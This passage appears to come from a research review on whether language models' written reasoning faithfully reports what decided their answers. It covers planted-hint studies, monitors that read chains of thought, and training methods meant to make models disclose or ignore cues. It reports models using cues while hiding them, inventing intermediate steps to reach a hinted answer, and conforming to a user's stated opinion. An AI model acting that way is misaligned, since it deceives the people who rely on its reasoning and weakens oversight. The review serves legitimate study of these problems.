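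A high score shows that the explanation contains information about the answer, but the model may have reached the answer without using the explanation. Of these two T5 models, the one that scored well predicted each label before writing the explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the label.

Hase and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, and ratings were barely related to the leakage-adjusted score. This is evidence that human ratings measure faithfulness poorly.

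### Planted hints in the prompt

None of these tests establishes what actually decided an answer. An experimenter can find out by planting a cue in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and running the same question with and without it. If the model answers C only when the cue is present, the cue made the difference, and the rationale should mention it. Unlike the cues that Ludan and colleagues planted in training data, this one is visible only in the prompt. There are three main outcomes:

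- **Not used:** the answer is the same without the cue.
- **Used and disclosed:** the cue changes the answer, and the rationale says so.
- **Used and hidden:** the cue changes the answer, and the rationale gives other reasons.

A rationale can also claim that a cue mattered when it did not, so a good test has to count false admissions too.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that made this kind of test well known. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the right one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter again, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When such biases favored wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. For "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt as a hint.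 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Neither experiment used SNLI, SQuAD or related datasets.

Newer models have produced very different figures. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from 12 open-weight models that reason before responding, all of them answers that misleading hints had influenced. Only 11.8% of the answers came with no acknowledgement of the hint. In another 55.4%, the model acknowledged it in its reasoning but not in its final response.

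Hase and Potts (2026) tested this for natural language inference in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added cues to SNLI items, with the labels reduced to entailed and not entailed, and gave the items to gpt-oss-120b. A second language model read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. It detected only 12% of the cases in which the cue had changed the answer. After Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b to disclose cues, the second model detected 87%, which shows that it could detect most cases when the cue was disclosed and that most of the cue use had been hidden before training.

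### What counts as disclosure

Some of the variation between studies probably comes from how they define disclosure. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the Stanford professor cue and has a language model look for "any reference to a professor, academic authority, or Stanford affiliation". A rationale that named the professor but argued for C on other grounds would pass, even though it would hide the cue's effect.

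*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which uses clinical questions, makes finer distinctions. Its judge decides whether the cue influenced the answer, served only as a final check, appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, or played no part. But the judge must choose "completely ignore" whenever the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, so its verdict alone can't distinguish hidden use from no use. To tell them apart, the experimenter still needs to run the question without the cue.

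Even that comparison can mislead when a model is close to undecided, because its answer may change between runs by chance. The experimenter would then wrongly count the change as evidence that the model used something its rationale left out.

Results also depend on the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) notes that most studies put the cue in the user's message and vary only its content. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that hint tests usually check one known cue and one predefined behavior. Its experiments found further unfaithful reasoning in Qwen3-8B without planted hints. They also found cases in which the reasoning stated no false cause but omitted something a reader would need to predict the model's choice.

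A model's confidence may reveal a shortcut that its written reasoning omits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measured how strongly a model favored particular answers after each step of its reasoning. On mathematics problems, confidence tended to be high from the start when the model took a shortcut and to rise gradually otherwise. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on problems whose index number was secretly the answer. Their method detected the shortcut with an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for a GPT-4o monitor that read the reasoning. With an open hint from a professor, the scores were 0.73 and 0.64, and on questions about computer code both were about 0.63.

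### Whether written reasoning determines the answer

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's decision. They require, among other things, that the answer depend on the written steps and that the steps disclose every critical cause. A hint that influences the answer but isn't mentioned in the steps violates the second requirement, though the answer may still meet the first. In one of their examples, a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". An analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it worked backward from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. The final answer may well have depended on that value, even though the model wrote it because of the hint.

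*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues agree that an explanation need not list every internal computation, but a person who checks the reasoning for bias needs to know about a hint that changes the answer. The reply is more convincing as a criticism of the measurement, because counting how often models mention hints does not show whether the written steps affected the answer.

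Researchers can test directly whether a written rationale reports what decided the answer by removing or altering its steps. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who treated reasoning as after-the-fact if the answer stayed the same without it. By this measure, faithfulness on eight multiple-choice benchmarks rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. The measure may partly reflect accuracy, as the paper's title suggests, because a more capable model can often answer correctly without written reasoning. An unchanged answer shows that the reasoning was unnecessary, but not that it was false.

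In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Task | Original accuracy | Error carried through |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
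| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easiest task, the model still reached the right answer nearly every time, usually without mentioning the error. The kinds of error differed between tasks, but the pattern also held across MMLU subjects, where the kinds of error were the same. The model followed errors to a wrong answer 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts.

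Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the explained variation to difficulty and less than 1% to the kind of error. This claim seems too strong. In BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic task, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Misleading statements did so between 18.6% and 24.2% of the time on each of the benchmark's three computational tasks, which include multistep arithmetic. A model may also fail to repeat a correct answer to a hard question for reasons unrelated to the altered step.

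Still, the results are good evidence that written reasoning can determine the answer when a model cannot answer correctly without it. They are weaker evidence that it does so on ordinary inference items. Current models got nearly all of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free items right, mostly without reasoning first, so they could probably answer most of them correctly even with a faulty rationale. Jia and Mu did not test natural language inference.

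Evidence from ordinary prompts is also mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on naturally worded factual comparisons and mathematics problems, but describes such cases as rare and most reasoning as faithful. It recommends using written reasoning to flag unreliable answers, not to certify good ones. Barez and colleagues take a largely similar view. They object to relying on written reasoning without further checks, but support using it for communication and monitoring.

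### How training can separate the answer from the reasoning

A model can learn to write correct-looking steps and ignore them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this with small networks trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each example had a problem, one intermediate step and an answer:

*a* × *b* − *c* → *d* − *c* → *o*.

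Here *d* is the product of *a* and *b*, and *o* is the answer. All calculations are modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. A network can calculate *o* from the intermediate step *d*, which takes one operation, or directly from the problem, which takes two. Both methods always give the correct answer on error-free data. To see which one a network had learned, the researchers replaced *d* with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

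When the training data had no errors, the networks used the intermediate step, probably because this was the simpler rule. The researchers then replaced a number in the problem in 1% of training examples and *d* in 10%, but kept the original answers. A network that relied on the step could now be right about 90% of the time, and one that relied on the problem about 99%.

The networks first learned to use the written step. Then, for a time, they gave every answer nearly equal probability if the step and the problem disagreed. Finally, they calculated the answer from the problem alone. They still wrote the step, but changing it no longer affected the answer. When errors in the steps were rare enough, the networks never made this switch. They also kept using the steps despite more errors when the problem was harder to solve directly.

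This suggests that training on imperfect rationales may be risky. Some of e-SNLI's explanations contain errors, while most of its labels are reliable, so a model might do better by ignoring the explanations. This is speculative, since the networks had only three layers and learned only one kind of arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful. They tested this on problems such as (*a* − *b*) × *c* → *d* × *c* → *o*, modulo 38, and separately examined those where *c* was 0, 2 or 19. They call these values shortcuts because they make an answer of 0 more likely. On these problems, the networks' answers depended less on the intermediate step, and the networks more often reached the right answer after writing a wrong step.

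But a network that always used the step would show the same pattern. When *c* is 0, the answer is 0 regardless of *d*, so changing *d* should make no difference. In general, a random replacement for *d* leaves the right answer unchanged with probability gcd(*c*, 38)/38, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. This probability is 1 for *c* = 0, 1/2 for *c* = 19 and 1/19 for *c* = 2. If the three values are equally common, such a network would keep its answer on about 52% of the shortcut problems, compared with 8% of all problems. The comparison is therefore little evidence that the networks used a shortcut.

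### Training a model to disclose cues

Hase and Potts tried to turn hidden cue use into disclosed cue use. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and the same question without it.
2. A second model reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the uncued question.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads to the right prediction.
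4. Training makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

While detection on SNLI rose to 87%, false alarms stayed below 3%, so gpt-oss-120b had not simply learned to blame the cue every time.

The training doesn't discourage the model from following cues. In one example from a set of ethical questions, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's donut and suggested it was not. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered that it was not.

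The method worked less well on other changes to the input. For questions from MMLU, Hase and Potts combined the detection rate and the false alarm rate into one score:

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)).

With cues that favored an answer, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72%. With cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, it rose only from 53% to 57%. A separate experiment on SNLI replaced the uncued question with a related one, for example about different entities. Giving the second model the reasoning along with the answer, rather than the answer alone, improved its predictions by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points after. Skills learned from cues did not carry over to these related questions.

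It is therefore uncertain whether such training would make a model disclose its use of a dataset's own artifacts. An experimenter can delete a professor's opinion without affecting the right answer, but deleting "not" from an SNLI hypothesis often changes it. When it does, the model should change its prediction, so the change isn't evidence of a shortcut.

### Making the answer follow the rationale

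Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, changes how a model chooses its answer, without further training. The method compares the probability of each possible next word *y* with and without the rationale *r*, given the question *q*:

new *p*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *q*, *r*) × [ *p*(*y* | *q*, *r*) / *p*(*y* | *q*) ]^α.

A higher α gives the rationale more influence, and Yamaguchi set it to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives answer A a probability of 0.1 and answer B 0.9 from the question alone, but gives A 0.4 and B 0.6 after reading the rationale. Normally it would still choose B. The method gives A a weight of 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1) = 1.6 and B a weight of 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.9) = 0.4, so A's probability becomes 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8.

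To test whether answers depended more on the rationale, Yamaguchi gave Qwen3-8B different rationales for GSM8K's mathematics problems.

| Rationale | Ordinary decoding | New method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| Correct one from the dataset | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| One from another problem | 43.4% | 27.8% |

The large drop with irrelevant rationales shows that the model relied more on the rationale it was given. The benefit with its own rationales was small. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 78.3% to 80.1%. In a hand check of the 1,319 test problems, the method corrected 10 answers that had not followed from a correct rationale and none where the rationale was wrong.

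Yamaguchi acknowledges that stronger dependence on a rationale doesn't make it faithful. The method can reduce a shortcut that goes directly from the question to the answer. If a cue has already influenced the rationale, as with the invented value in the trigonometry problem, the method would increase the cue's effect. Yamaguchi did not test the method on planted hints or natural language inference.

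### Training a model to ignore cues

Consistency training aims to stop cue use altogether by teaching a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One trains the model to reproduce its uncued answers when a cue is present, two match its internal activity on cued and uncued prompts, and the fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, including LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning.

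All four made the models less likely to follow a suggested wrong answer. On Gemma, two removed at least three quarters of this behavior and the others removed about half. All four also reduced the influence of correct suggestions. To test this, the researchers took questions that a model got wrong by itself and added either a correct or an incorrect suggestion before the answer options. Before training, the models followed each kind on more than half of the questions. After training, the effect of correct suggestions had fallen by about as much as that of incorrect ones, with differences between −2 and 7 percentage points.

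The training rewards ignoring the cue, since a model that ignores it can always give consistent answers. This is harmless if the cue is worthless, but a person's suggestion may be worth considering. Gupta and colleagues gave one method training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct. This mostly weakened the training's effect and did not teach the model to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

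The effect also depended on the cue's position. All the training cues came before the question. When the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal activity reduced harmful cue following by less than a tenth. Training also left the mechanism behind cue following in place. A few attention heads carry the cue's influence to the answer, and resetting them to their state without the cue corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers.

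The models answered with a single letter and no rationale, so the experiment could not show whether a rationale would have mentioned the remaining influence.
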